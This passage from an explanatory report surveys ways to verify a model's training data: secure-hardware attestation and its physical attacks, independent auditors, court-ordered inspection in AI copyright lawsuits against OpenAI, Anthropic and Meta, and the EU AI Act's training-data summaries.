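In property attestation, the protected program computes a property of the dataset, and the chip signs the result together with the dataset's hash. If the same hash appears in the statement about training, the verifier knows the result describes the data the model was trained on.

Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, used this to produce signed entries for "model cards" and "datasheets", the short descriptions that developers publish with models and datasets. For example, their system attested the distribution of race and sex in a set of census records and a set of face photographs. Hashing and signing added 0.36 percent to the time for the census records and about 2 percent for the photographs. They expect the method to work for any property that Python code can express.

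The protected program could search the developer's corpus for the publisher's articles. The publisher would encrypt its 10,000 articles so that only the program could read them, and the developer would do the same with its corpus. The program would report how many of the articles have a near-copy in the corpus, and neither side would see the other's texts.

In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a system with this kind of two-way secrecy for safety tests. The developer loads a secret model, the auditor loads secret test questions, and the system releases only the score. They ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on protected processors without a GPU. This cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on an ordinary processor and $0.12 on a GPU. The system doesn't attest anything about training data, but a publisher could use the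 same arrangement to get a trustworthy measurement of a model's loss on a planted marker.

### Cost and scale

| Study | Task | Largest model | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duddu and colleagues | Training without a GPU | 14.7 million weights | At most 0.32% |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | Training on one H100 GPU | 124 million weights | About 6% |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | LoRA fine-tuning on one H100 GPU | 8 billion weights | About 2% or less |
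| Asad and Grunseid | Training on eight B200 GPUs | About 43 billion weights | 11% to 13% |

The first three rows give only the overhead that hashing and signing add to a run already taking place in a protected area. That run can be very slow without a GPU. One of Duddu and colleagues' models took 59 hours to train, although it had only 2 million weights.

The last row gives the slowdown from the protection itself, which Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured without attestation in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. A developer would face the overhead of both the protection and attestation. Almost all of the measured slowdown came from encrypting the traffic between GPUs, and it rose to 24 percent with a less precise number format.

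Hashing a very large corpus is practical. Chantasantitam and colleagues needed about 2.4 milliseconds per record, so a billion records would take one processor core about 28 days, or 32 cores less than a day.

Training across many machines is a bigger obstacle. In NVIDIA's protected mode, a GPU can't exchange data directly with the network card, so everything has to pass through the processor. Asad and Grunseid explain why this is slower but did not measure the slowdown. They hope a new standard for connecting devices securely will remove the detour. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that each machine could sign for its share of the data, since the products of hashes can be multiplied together. They leave open what to do if some machines are corrupted. Developers pre-train leading models on thousands of GPUs, so these measurements are a poor guide to the overhead of attesting such a run.

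A developer can train on ordinary GPUs and use secure hardware only for checks. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a design for companies that fine-tune models on a customer's data. The company saves hashes and intermediate values during training. Afterwards, the customer picks random blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over a few training steps, and a protected processor recalculates them. The customer never sees the weights. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) also uses a protected processor to check a random part of the GPU's work, but for a training method that limits what a model can reveal about any one record.

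In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, an attacker inserts 1,401 poisoned items into the training data, which affects at least 22 of the blocks that receive data. If the customer checks 10 percent of those blocks, the chance of catching the attacker is 1 − 0.9²², or about 90 percent. If the attacker tampers with only one block, the chance falls to 10 percent.

Other systems attest the steps around training. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) attaches signed claims about the datasets, code and settings to the hash of the finished model file, so that nobody can pass the claims off as describing another model. Such a signature shows who made a claim but doesn't prove that the claim is true. Chantasantitam and colleagues point out that the secure hardware in the Atlas framework of Spoczynski and colleagues doesn't protect the GPU, where most of the training takes place.

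### Who has read the program?

The hash of a program identifies it but doesn't reveal what it does. A training program could have the publisher's articles hidden in its code, download them during the run, or start from weights already trained on them. The chip would still sign a correct statement in each case. Someone the verifier trusts therefore has to read the program and the software it depends on.

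The training code may be a trade secret too, which is a problem if the verifier has to read it. In Duddu and colleagues' design, an outside party can certify which properties a given program is allowed to attest, so the verifier doesn't have to read the code. They also leave facts such as the origin of the data to outside certifiers, because a chip can check only how the documents are labelled.

The verifier must also trust the chip maker, whose keys authenticate every statement. A court may accept Intel or NVIDIA as a neutral party in a copyright case, but a foreign government probably would not. Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that rival states are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone the vendors' own.

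### Attacks by someone who has the machine

The signing key is only as safe as the hardware that holds it, and the developer often owns that hardware. In October 2025, researchers mainly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. The encryption always turned the same content into the same coded form, so the researchers could work out secret values from repeated patterns.

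According to The Hacker News (2025), researchers extracted keys from fully updated Intel and AMD systems, in some cases including the keys that sign attestations. They could also use stolen keys to defeat NVIDIA's GPU attestation and run AI programs without any protection. Two slightly earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on servers with an older type of memory.

The chip makers mostly replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that physical attacks of this kind remain out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no fix for the same reason, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* says the same about another attack that requires access to the motherboard. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* also describes a third attack, on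 the firmware of AMD's security processor, as out of scope, but AMD released fixes for it in December 2025. NVIDIA acknowledged TEE.fail and was preparing a statement, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

This position makes sense for the usual customer, who rents a server from a cloud company and doesn't expect its staff to tamper with the hardware, but not for a dispute about training data, where the party under suspicion may own the data center. A developer that extracts a signing key can produce a valid signature for any combination of program, dataset and model, so it could attest that it trained on a corpus without the publisher's articles when it had in fact trained on them. Chantasantitam et al. and Jin et al. also exclude attacks on the hardware from their security claims.

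The developer could train on rented machines instead, which would put the signing keys out of its reach. But the cloud company could then attack the hardware and read the corpus, and a verifier would have to trust that the company wasn't helping the developer. Using chips from several makers doesn't solve both problems either. Schnabl and colleagues note that if the parties repeat an audit on several types of hardware, an attacker must break all of them to fake the result, but only one to leak the data.

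Cankaya would rely on guards and inspections. Devices on a data centre's cables would send the verifier hashes of the traffic, and the owner would keep the records. The verifier would later pick random records for examination in an isolated room, on separate machines whose results both sides can compare. Neither side would have to trust the other's chips. This design, like Shavit's jointly trusted cluster, is meant for agreements between states.

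### An auditor who publishes only a finding

The older solution is to have a trusted, independent auditor inspect the data in confidence and publish only a finding, for example that the corpus contains none of the listed articles. Schnabl and colleagues write that audits of AI systems currently rely on contracts or manual procedures.

To examine an exclusion claim, an auditor needs the corpus, the training code and the training record. The auditor can work on the developer's premises without taking copies away, under a contract that forbids revealing anything but the finding. The parties can also agree beforehand on the possible wordings of the finding, so that it doesn't reveal a secret. An auditor can do things that a chip can't, such as reading licence agreements, questioning the staff who collected the data and asking why a folder is missing.

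An auditor selected and paid by the developer has a reason not to offend the developer. Schnabl and colleagues warn that conflicting incentives can lead to audits that don't serve the public, and that people involved in an audit may steal data. A regulator could appoint the auditor and bill the developer, or the publisher and the developer could jointly choose and pay one.

Some developers already submit their models to an outside certifier. Duddu and colleagues describe one such service, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It calculates scores for a model and signs the results. They point out that this doesn't help when the developer can't show the dataset to the certifier.

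A data trust, an organisation that manages data on behalf of others, could sometimes avoid that difficulty. The public trust proposed in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, for example, would know from its own records which documents it had supplied to a developer, but not what else the developer had used.

Two companies can also share the auditor's job so that neither sees the data. In *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (2023), Duddu and colleagues describe a method in which the developer splits every number in its dataset into two random-looking shares and gives one to each company. For instance, it can split 37 into 812 and 225, which add up to 1,037, and keeping only the last three digits gives back 37. Neither share reveals anything alone. The companies jointly check the claimed property and train the model on the shares, and the data stays secret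 as long as they don't pool them. Duddu and colleagues object that this is slow and requires retraining the model for every new verification.

| | Secure hardware | Human auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Who could give a false result | The chip maker, anyone who extracts a signing key, or the author of the program | The auditor, or staff who hide material from it |
| Who could leak the data | Anyone who breaks the protection | The auditor |
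| Link between data and weights | The chip signs it during training | The auditor needs training records or a rerun |
| Licences and origin of the data | Can only confirm labels | Can examine documents and question people |
| Can others check the result? | Yes, the signature and the program's hash | Only by repeating the inspection |

Secure hardware and auditors can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. An auditor could read the secret training code, publish its hash with a description of what the code does, and guard the machines during the run. The chip would then attest that this code produced the model. The auditor would not need to see the training data, and the developer would have no opportunity to attach a device to the memory.

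Attestation has to be set up before training starts. If a developer trained its model on ordinary GPUs and saved no intermediate values, a chip can't attest the run afterwards, and an auditor has to work with whatever files, invoices and recollections are left.

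## Inspection of training data under court order

A developer can choose its auditor and decide what to show them, but it must comply with a court order. In American civil lawsuits, each side can demand evidence from the other before trial, even evidence that hurts the side holding it. This stage, called discovery, revealed much of what is publicly known about how Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI downloaded books from pirate libraries.

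### Relevance, proportionality and secrecy

Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a party demand any material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case, unless it is privileged. To judge proportionality, a court considers how much is at stake, how important the material is to the dispute, which side has access to it, and whether the burden of producing it outweighs the benefit. Relevance is easy to show in a copyright case about training because the claimant has to prove copying, so the parties mostly argue about proportionality.

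A publisher that sues a developer can demand documents and data, ask the developer to admit or deny that certain articles were in its training data, and question witnesses under oath in a deposition before trial. If the publisher deposes the developer itself, the developer has to name a representative and prepare that person to testify on its behalf.

A developer cannot block inspection merely because its training data is a trade secret, since federal law gives trade secrets no absolute privilege. Rule 26 instead allows the judge to issue a protective order under which the developer reveals the secret only in a specified way. Such orders usually sort evidence into levels of confidentiality. Material marked "attorneys' eyes only" may go to the other side's outside lawyers, to approved experts and to the court, but not to the client. If the corpus is marked this way, the publisher's executives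 would never see it and might have to consider a settlement offer without seeing the evidence behind it. The court can hold a lawyer or expert who leaks the material in contempt.

### Inside the inspection room

Authors including Paul Tremblay sued OpenAI in California in 2023. In September 2024 their case, *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, produced one of the first inspection protocols written specifically for training data, according to Sterne Kessler. The protocol adapted the rules software companies use when they must show source code to an opposing party. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that the plaintiffs' side had to inspect the data in a secure room, on a computer isolated from the internet and other networks. OpenAI also had to supply a guide explaining the data's layout and format and how to search it.

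Ten days later, a New York court approved a similar protocol for the lawsuits by the New York Times and the Daily News newspaper group. The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2024) shows how such an inspection works.

The data stays at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco or at another secure place that OpenAI chooses. The newspapers' lawyers and experts give five days' notice and work there during office hours, though they can arrange for a search program to run day and night. Their laptop connects to the machine that holds the data but not to any unauthorised device. They can ask for additional software if they have a licence for it, need it for the review and supply it seven days ahead. OpenAI may refuse the software only on reasonable grounds.

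Phones, cameras and storage devices stay outside the room. The experts take notes on a separate computer. They may write down which files contain matches, how many matches there are and how close the matches are, but they may not copy any training text or encrypt their notes. OpenAI may watch them from outside the room, but only to prevent copying. It must also provide an unmonitored room nearby with internet access.

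An expert who wants to show a passage to the judge saves it in a folder named "Print Request", with the file name, location and line numbers. OpenAI then has seven business days either to hand over a numbered copy or to object, for instance because the request is excessive. If the two sides can't agree, the judge decides.

Everyone who reviews the data must qualify under the protective order and sign a confidentiality agreement. The newspapers must give OpenAI each reviewer's name five business days before their first visit. Reviewers show photo identification and sign a log when they arrive, and the log also records when they leave.

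Under these rules, the publisher's expert could search for all 10,000 articles and leave with a list of file names and match scores. Private set intersection would give roughly the same result, but here the developer relies on the expert's discretion instead of cryptography. The expert can also look for near-copies, read the surrounding files and change the search after seeing the first results.

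OpenAI shows the data as kept in the ordinary course of business, and may add more if it finds any later. The newspapers can ask for data they think is missing, but they first have to learn that it exists. The protocol also doesn't establish that the files in the room are the ones OpenAI trained the model on.

A protocol from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by authors against the developer of the Claude models, goes a little further on that point. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Training Data* (2025) covers source code as well as training data, so an expert may be able to check which files the training program was written to read. It specifies Python and four common packages for analysing data and text as the search software. It also allows the experts to use a script to select passages for printing, and lets the parties agree to send parts of the data elsewhere for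 inspection.

### Search tools, sampling and scale

According to Sterne Kessler, the writers suing OpenAI in *Tremblay* cancelled a search of one dataset for a single book because it was going to take more than six hours. At six hours per search, looking for the publisher's 10,000 articles one at a time would take almost seven years. A program that first indexes short word sequences can search for all the articles together, so the choice of software largely determines what an inspection can find. In a music case against the company behind the song generator Udio, the record labels could search the training audio with Audible Magic, a program that recognises recordings.

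Developers also argue that a request is disproportionate because of the data's size. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another case brought by authors, the court limited discovery to the refined data because the raw data was "massive compared to the datasets actually used", but it ordered Meta to produce datasets used for fine-tuning. The plaintiffs had shown that Meta made some of these from datasets containing copyrighted works, so they could have included parts of the plaintiffs' books, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025).

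Sterne Kessler suggest that a developer could offer an index or a list of hashes instead of the data itself. This would be inexpensive, but with ordinary hashes of whole documents the publisher would again find only exact copies.

Sampling has a different weakness, which is that it misses most of the individual works. Suppose the court lets the publisher search a random 1 percent of the billion documents, and all 10,000 articles are in the corpus. The search will find about 100 of them. This proves that the corpus contains the publisher's work and lets the publisher estimate that the developer used between about 8,000 and 12,000 articles. But the search has only a 1 percent chance of finding any particular article. American law sets statutory damages per work, so a claimant that wants them has to show which works the developer copied.

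In January 2025, the *Tremblay* court had to decide how much of English Colang, a dataset OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, the authors could receive. OpenAI offered only the documents of 20,000 words or more and said that the complete dataset would be burdensome to produce and less secure on another system. The authors replied that the subset would not reveal every infringement. If a book was split into chapters, for example, each chapter could fall below the limit, and nearly all newspaper articles would.

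According to Debevoise, the court ordered OpenAI to produce the complete dataset in its original format. The authors' lawyers would therefore receive the data, not just inspect it. To protect the data, the court kept its size and technical details secret and told the parties to file an updated security protocol under seal, so the public can't tell exactly how the lawyers must store it. The order shows that a court can require a developer to hand over a whole training dataset if a smaller production would hide relevant copies.

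### The erased search results

According to the *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions* (2026), inspection has been much harder for The New York Times and the other news publishers than their protocol suggests. The memorandum is one party's argument, and many of its passages are redacted.

At a hearing in September 2024, OpenAI told the court that it lacked tools to search its training data efficiently and proposed that the publishers do the searching. The publishers say that nearly a dozen disruptions occurred in the first week of the inspection. They say that OpenAI refused to install some of their software and shut down searches already running.

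On 20 November 2024, the publishers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased all their programs and search results from one of the machines set aside for them. They said they had no reason to believe this was deliberate. Much of the data was recoverable, but without its original folder structure and file names, which showed where in the training data each match had come from. OpenAI denied that any files had been lost. It said that the publishers had asked for a change to the machine's settings, and that this change had removed the folder structure and some file names from a drive meant for temporary storage.

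The erasure affected the publishers' search results, not the training data, so the publishers could repeat the work. They still lost time, and they say they spent another three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run. An expert who can't take copies out of the room depends on the opposing party to keep the results safe. A protocol could reduce this risk by letting the expert save a daily list of matches with a neutral party.

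In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. They say a company witness revealed in a second deposition, in April 2026, that OpenAI could search for their articles and had already done so, contrary to what it had told the court for two years. Most of the penalties they want concern ChatGPT's conversation logs, which are evidence of the model's output, not its training data. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid having to prove their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). The motion was still pending in September.

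### Books1, Books2 and legal privilege

In the authors' cases against OpenAI, the datasets no longer existed. *Opinion & Order* (Stein, 2026) recounts their history. In 2018, an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from Library Genesis (LibGen), a website that distributes books without permission. OpenAI made two datasets, Books1 and Books2, from such downloads and used them to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It deleted both datasets in mid-2022, before anyone had sued it over them.

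In March 2024, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the company had deleted the datasets "due to their non-use". When the authors asked whether there were other reasons, OpenAI refused to answer, citing attorney–client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. Privilege gives much stronger protection than trade secrecy, because a protective order can't overcome it. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew the statement about non-use.

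Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles discovery in the case, ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had waived its privilege. She found that it had disclosed one of its reasons, had kept changing its position, and had put its good faith in question by denying that it wilfully infringed copyright. The ruling would have given the authors access to the lawyers' 2022 messages about the deletion and LibGen.

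Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the case, set this ruling aside on 6 February 2026. Stein held that "non-use" was a fact about the datasets and revealed no legal advice, and that OpenAI had never abandoned its claim to privilege. He also held that denying wilful infringement was different from claiming good faith. OpenAI had promised not to make a good-faith defence, so it can't tell the jury that its employees believed the downloads were lawful. Both judges agreed that the exception for communications that further a crime or fraud did not apply.

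OpenAI eventually recovered versions of both datasets and gave them to the authors, who say these versions are incomplete. As further evidence, the authors' *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* (2026) states that OpenAI called the datasets "Libgen1" and "Libgen2" internally and changed the names for its paper on GPT-3. It also states that OpenAI and its partner Microsoft do not dispute copying the authors' works but argue that the copying was fair use, an exception in American copyright law.

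The authors can still make their inclusion claim despite the deletion, because the company's documents and a recovered copy survived. The reasons for the deletion could affect damages, since a court can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, but the deletion has made those reasons hard to establish. In July 2026 the authors were planning their own motion over the destroyed data.

In early September 2026, the parties in both groups of cases asked for summary judgment, which a judge can grant without a trial if there is no genuine dispute about the important facts. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that Stein had not ruled by 2 November. The last replies were due on 6 November.

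### What evidence decided cases

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup could rely on the company's own records, which showed that it had downloaded about 200,000 books from the Books3 collection, at least five million copies from LibGen and at least two million from PiLiMi, another pirate library. Anthropic later bought millions of printed books and scanned them. In June 2025, Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, but that keeping the pirated copies in a permanent library was not. He assumed for the ruling that Claude had memorised the plaintiffs' books, so nobody had to prove it by testing the model.

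Anthropic settled the remaining claims for $1.5 billion. The list of covered works started with the more than seven million copies it had downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi. A work stayed on the list only if it had a standard book identifier (an ISBN or Amazon's ASIN) and its copyright had been registered within five years of publication. Registration also had to come before Anthropic's download or within three months of publication. After duplicates were removed, 482,460 works remained, so the settlement came to about $3,100 per work before legal costs.

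An author could therefore be paid without showing that Claude had trained on the book. The list established that Anthropic had downloaded a copy, which is easier to verify because a download leaves a named file. It does not prove that a particular Claude model trained on a particular book. A book's absence from the list is even weaker evidence about training, since the author may simply have registered the book too late.

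In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided two days after the *Bartz* ruling, Meta also did not dispute that it had used the authors' books. Tests could make its Llama models reproduce no more than about 50 words from any one book, so the authors would have struggled to prove inclusion by extraction. They lost because they offered too little evidence that Llama harmed the market for their books. Judge Vince Chhabria described the record as thin, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*.

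The training data was decisive in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a case about a legal search tool. Sterne Kessler write that access to the data led to a ruling of infringement in February 2025 because the judge could see the copied passages in it.

The courts' 2026 orders also show the value of internal documents. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers and authors parts of its president's journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Stein's February ruling limits this approach by protecting the lawyers' messages from disclosure.

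The news publishers' case allows a rare comparison between searching the data and testing the model. The publishers say 10.8 million of their works are at issue. According to PPC Land, their experts contend that OpenAI used 6.3 million of these, or 58 percent, in training. Experts for three of the publisher groups also tried to extract articles from OpenAI's models, including non-public models. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) reports that they used more than 250 million prompts and obtained partial text from less than 2.6 percent of those groups' works. OpenAI cites this result as evidence that its models rarely reproduce articles, but it also shows how many articles a publisher without access to the data could miss.

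The Times and the Daily News group ask for summary judgment only where at least 80 percent of an article's three-word sequences also occur in OpenAI's copy and the two texts share a run of 16 words. They remove quotations first, presumably because many newspapers quote the same speech. A 500-word article has 498 three-word sequences, so at least 399 have to match. A page that copies 100 consecutive words of the article contains only 98 of them, about 20 percent, so it would fall below the threshold despite sharing a run much longer than 16 words. The publishers would leave such cases to a jury.

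OpenAI argues that there is no evidence that it copied the remaining 4.5 million works. An article may have gone unmatched because OpenAI did not copy it, because the copy differed too much from the original, or because the data OpenAI showed was incomplete.

### How far an inspection can be trusted

If an expert finds the flood article in a dataset, and a training log shows that a model used that dataset, the inclusion claim is practically settled. Both sides can read the file, and no statistical error rate is involved. The file's location may also reveal how the developer got the article. One of OpenAI's datasets, for instance, was an archive of more than 1.8 million New York Times articles that the company had obtained from a research organisation. No test of the model could have revealed this source or the licence terms, which, according to the publishers, allowed only non-commercial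 education, research and technology development in linguistics.

An exclusion claim is much harder to verify by inspection, because the publisher has to trust that the developer has produced everything. The developer searches its own storage, decides which folders count as training data and copies them to the inspection machine. Its lawyers certify its discovery responses after a reasonable inquiry, but they depend on what the engineers tell them.

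An expert can check the production against other records. Suppose the training log shows that the model processed one trillion tokens in a single pass, but the files in the inspection room contain only 980 billion. The developer then has to explain the missing 20 billion. This check would expose the omission of a large dataset but could easily miss the publisher's 10 million tokens. Invoices, download logs and staff messages can reveal smaller omissions if someone mentioned the omitted data in writing.

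Anyone who lies under oath takes a personal risk. But a witness may also not know the answer, especially in a company where different teams collected, cleaned and used the data. If the publishers' account of the two OpenAI depositions is right, a false impression can last for years, and persistent questioning can correct it.

Rule 37 lets a judge punish a party that disobeys a discovery order. If a party loses electronic evidence that it should have kept, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. The judge can impose the most severe measures, such as telling the jury to assume that the lost evidence was unfavourable, only after finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. A party must keep evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. OpenAI deleted Books1 and Books2 before it was sued over them, so it matters whether it expected a lawsuit in 2022, and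 the best evidence of that may be in privileged messages.

Developers also face conflicting pressures over keeping pirated books. *Magistrate Judge Wang rules v. OpenAI again* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) points out that Alsup criticised Anthropic for keeping them permanently, whereas Wang found that deleting them could be evidence of wilful infringement. A developer that has to delete a dataset could first deposit a list of its contents and a commitment to it with a neutral party. An expert could then check whether any copy found later was complete.

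### Would a court admit the technical tests?

A claimant needs an expert witness to present a statistical test at trial. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the claimant must show that, more likely than not, the expert's testimony will help the court, rests on sufficient facts, and applies reliable methods reliably to the case. The judge decides this before the jury hears the expert.

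In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed factors that a judge can consider when assessing a scientific method: whether it can be and has been tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, its known or potential error rate, whether there are standards for using it, and whether it is generally accepted in its field. A method doesn't have to satisfy all of them.

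A comparison between the publisher's articles and the developer's files should pass easily, because the other side's expert can repeat it. The two sides may dispute the 80 percent threshold, but the judge can look at the matching texts. Courts are also familiar with hashes, since Rule 902 of the same rules lets a qualified person certify that a digital copy is authentic, usually by comparing hash values. This makes it easy to prove that a file is the one the developer committed to, but not that the developer trained on it.

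The expert can state a maximum error rate of k/|X| for a randomly drawn marker if a witness or a dated record confirms the draw.

Inferring from long verbatim passages that a model was trained on a book has no exact error rate, but a judge can compare the passages with the results of tests on books published after the model's training. A developer will want to know how many prompts failed to produce such passages. In *Tremblay*, the court protected the authors' prompt tests from disclosure as part of their lawyers' preparation, according to Akin Gump's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI asked for the prompts behind an exhibit in the New York Times's complaint and for permission to question the consultant who had worked on it.

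An expert who testifies at trial must disclose the data behind their opinion, so secrecy is harder to maintain at that stage. Prompts that failed to produce copied text are very important for estimating how often customers receive it, but they hardly weaken a match of several hundred distinctive words as evidence of training.

Dataset inference could pass in a favourable case. The expert would have to show that the unused articles are a fair comparison, ideally by running the same test on a second collection from the same publisher, one the developer could not have used.

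Membership inference on a single article would be the hardest evidence to get admitted. Researchers have tested it extensively and published the results, which are mostly unfavourable. Nobody outside the developer can measure the false positive rate for that article and that model, and a judge could exclude the evidence for that reason alone. A more lenient judge could admit it, since the Supreme Court wrote in *Daubert* that cross-examination and contrary evidence are the usual remedies for weak but admissible testimony. The developer's lawyer would then ask the expert how many of the flagged articles were likely to be false positives.

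One expert could confirm that a cryptographic proof or the signature on a secure chip's statement is valid, which is a routine calculation. A second expert would still have to explain what the program did and why the court should believe that no other data entered the training. If the chip is in the developer's own building, the claimant could respond by citing the manufacturers' statements that such chips don't protect against physical attacks.

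A test that fails Rule 702 can still help earlier in the case, because the rule governs testimony, not discovery requests. A suspicious result on several thousand articles could help persuade a judge that searching a particular dataset is worth the cost. Once the publisher can search the data, it no longer needs the test to prove that its articles were included. It would need a test at trial mainly if the developer had deleted the data and left no good records, or was beyond the court's reach.

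## Disclosure laws and rules on the burden of proof

Because suing a developer to find out what it trained on is expensive for publishers, some legislatures require developers to tell the public. The EU's AI Act has required this disclosure since August 2025 for new general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. California's disclosure requirement took effect in January 2026. Other proposals would make developers answer questions from individual rights holders, or let courts assume that a developer used a work unless the developer shows otherwise.

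### What the EU asks for

Article 53 of the AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form for this summary, which covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning. Open models are not exempt. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

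| Kind of data | What the developer has to publish | What it may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| All text | One of three sizes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more | The exact amount and the mix of sources |
| Public datasets | Names of "large" ones and a general description of the rest | Names of the smaller ones |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video | Names of the licensors |
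| Other private datasets | Names that are already publicly known, and a general description of the rest | All other names |
| Web pages it crawled | The crawler's name and behaviour, the dates, and the top 10 percent of domains by amount of content | The other domains and all individual pages |

The Commission withheld these details from the public to protect trade secrets. It asks for little about licensed data because the rights holders already know about the contracts they signed. It also decided that a list of individual works would go beyond a "summary".

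A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3 percent of all the public data of that type that the developer used. A collection of 200,000 books, about the size of the pirated Books3, contains about 20 billion tokens if the average book has 100,000 tokens. A developer whose public datasets contain more than about 670 billion tokens of text would therefore not have to name such a collection.

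The list of domains is the most useful part for the publisher. Suppose all of the developer's billion documents came from its crawler. At most 100,000 websites can have supplied 10,000 average-length documents each, so if the crawl covered more than a million websites, the publisher's site must be in the top 10 percent. Smaller companies have to list only the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer, so their lists could easily omit the publisher.

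But this list covers only pages that the developer crawled or paid someone to crawl. A developer that took the articles from Common Crawl, a free public copy of much of the web, has to name Common Crawl but not the websites in it. A missing domain therefore doesn't show that the developer left the site out of its training data. The Commission recommends but doesn't require that developers tell rights holders on request whether they used content from an unlisted domain.

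### What developers have published

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before the Commission could start enforcing the rule.

There is no official register of summaries, as Maynard points out on a blog that compares them. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab had found 80 for *GPAI Training Transparency*, its website that grades them. The lab also listed 46 models that it believes need a summary but for which it could find none.

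OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. These are the answers that matter most to a publisher:

| Question | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Large public datasets | Text from Common Crawl |
| Licences from rights holders | Neither yes nor no; partnerships "may include" access to archives |
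| Other private datasets | Yes, but no names |
| Crawler and dates | GPTBot, about March 2013 to May 2026 |
| Most relevant domains | Categories such as "legal and government resources", but no names |

This gives the publisher two leads. It can look up its pages in the index that Common Crawl publishes of the pages it has copied, and it can search its own server logs for visits by GPTBot. If it finds its articles in either, OpenAI could have trained on them. But the publisher can't tell whether OpenAI did, because OpenAI also filters its data and removes duplicates.

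The template asks for the domain names themselves, and OpenAI gave none. OpenAI also doesn't explain the 2013 date it gives. It has existed only since December 2015, so it can't have crawled anything in 2013.

The publisher would learn much more from the summary for Apertus, a model from the Swiss AI Initiative. According to Maynard, its developers used public datasets and ran no crawler of their own. The publisher can download datasets like these and search them for its articles. Finding them is good evidence that the model was trained on them, although the developers may have filtered them out before training. If the search finds nothing, the publisher still has to trust that the developers named every dataset.

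### What the Commission can check

A summary is the developer's own statement, so its value as evidence depends on whether anyone can check it and what happens if it is false. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand corrections and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can request documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It can impose the same fines for incorrect or misleading answers. If the answers are not enough, Article 92 lets it examine the model itself.

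The Commission could therefore ask OpenAI for the domain names behind its categories. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, is investigating whether the summaries comply with the rules, according to a Euractiv report cited by the AI Accountability Lab.

The AI Office checks whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but the European Commission states that it will not assess individual works or check whether a developer used specific content. The office could easily catch an empty field, but an omitted dataset would be much harder to notice. The form's size ranges don't help, because the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens and the publisher's articles contain only 10 million.

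A large fine is a weak deterrent if detection is unlikely. If a false entry has a 1 percent chance of being detected, a fine of 3 percent of turnover costs the developer an average of 0.03 percent of turnover. An omitted dataset might be discovered if a former employee reports it, or if a model reproduces a book that none of the declared sources contain. An expert in an American lawsuit might also find it, but a protective order could forbid the expert from telling the Commission.

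### California's AB 2013

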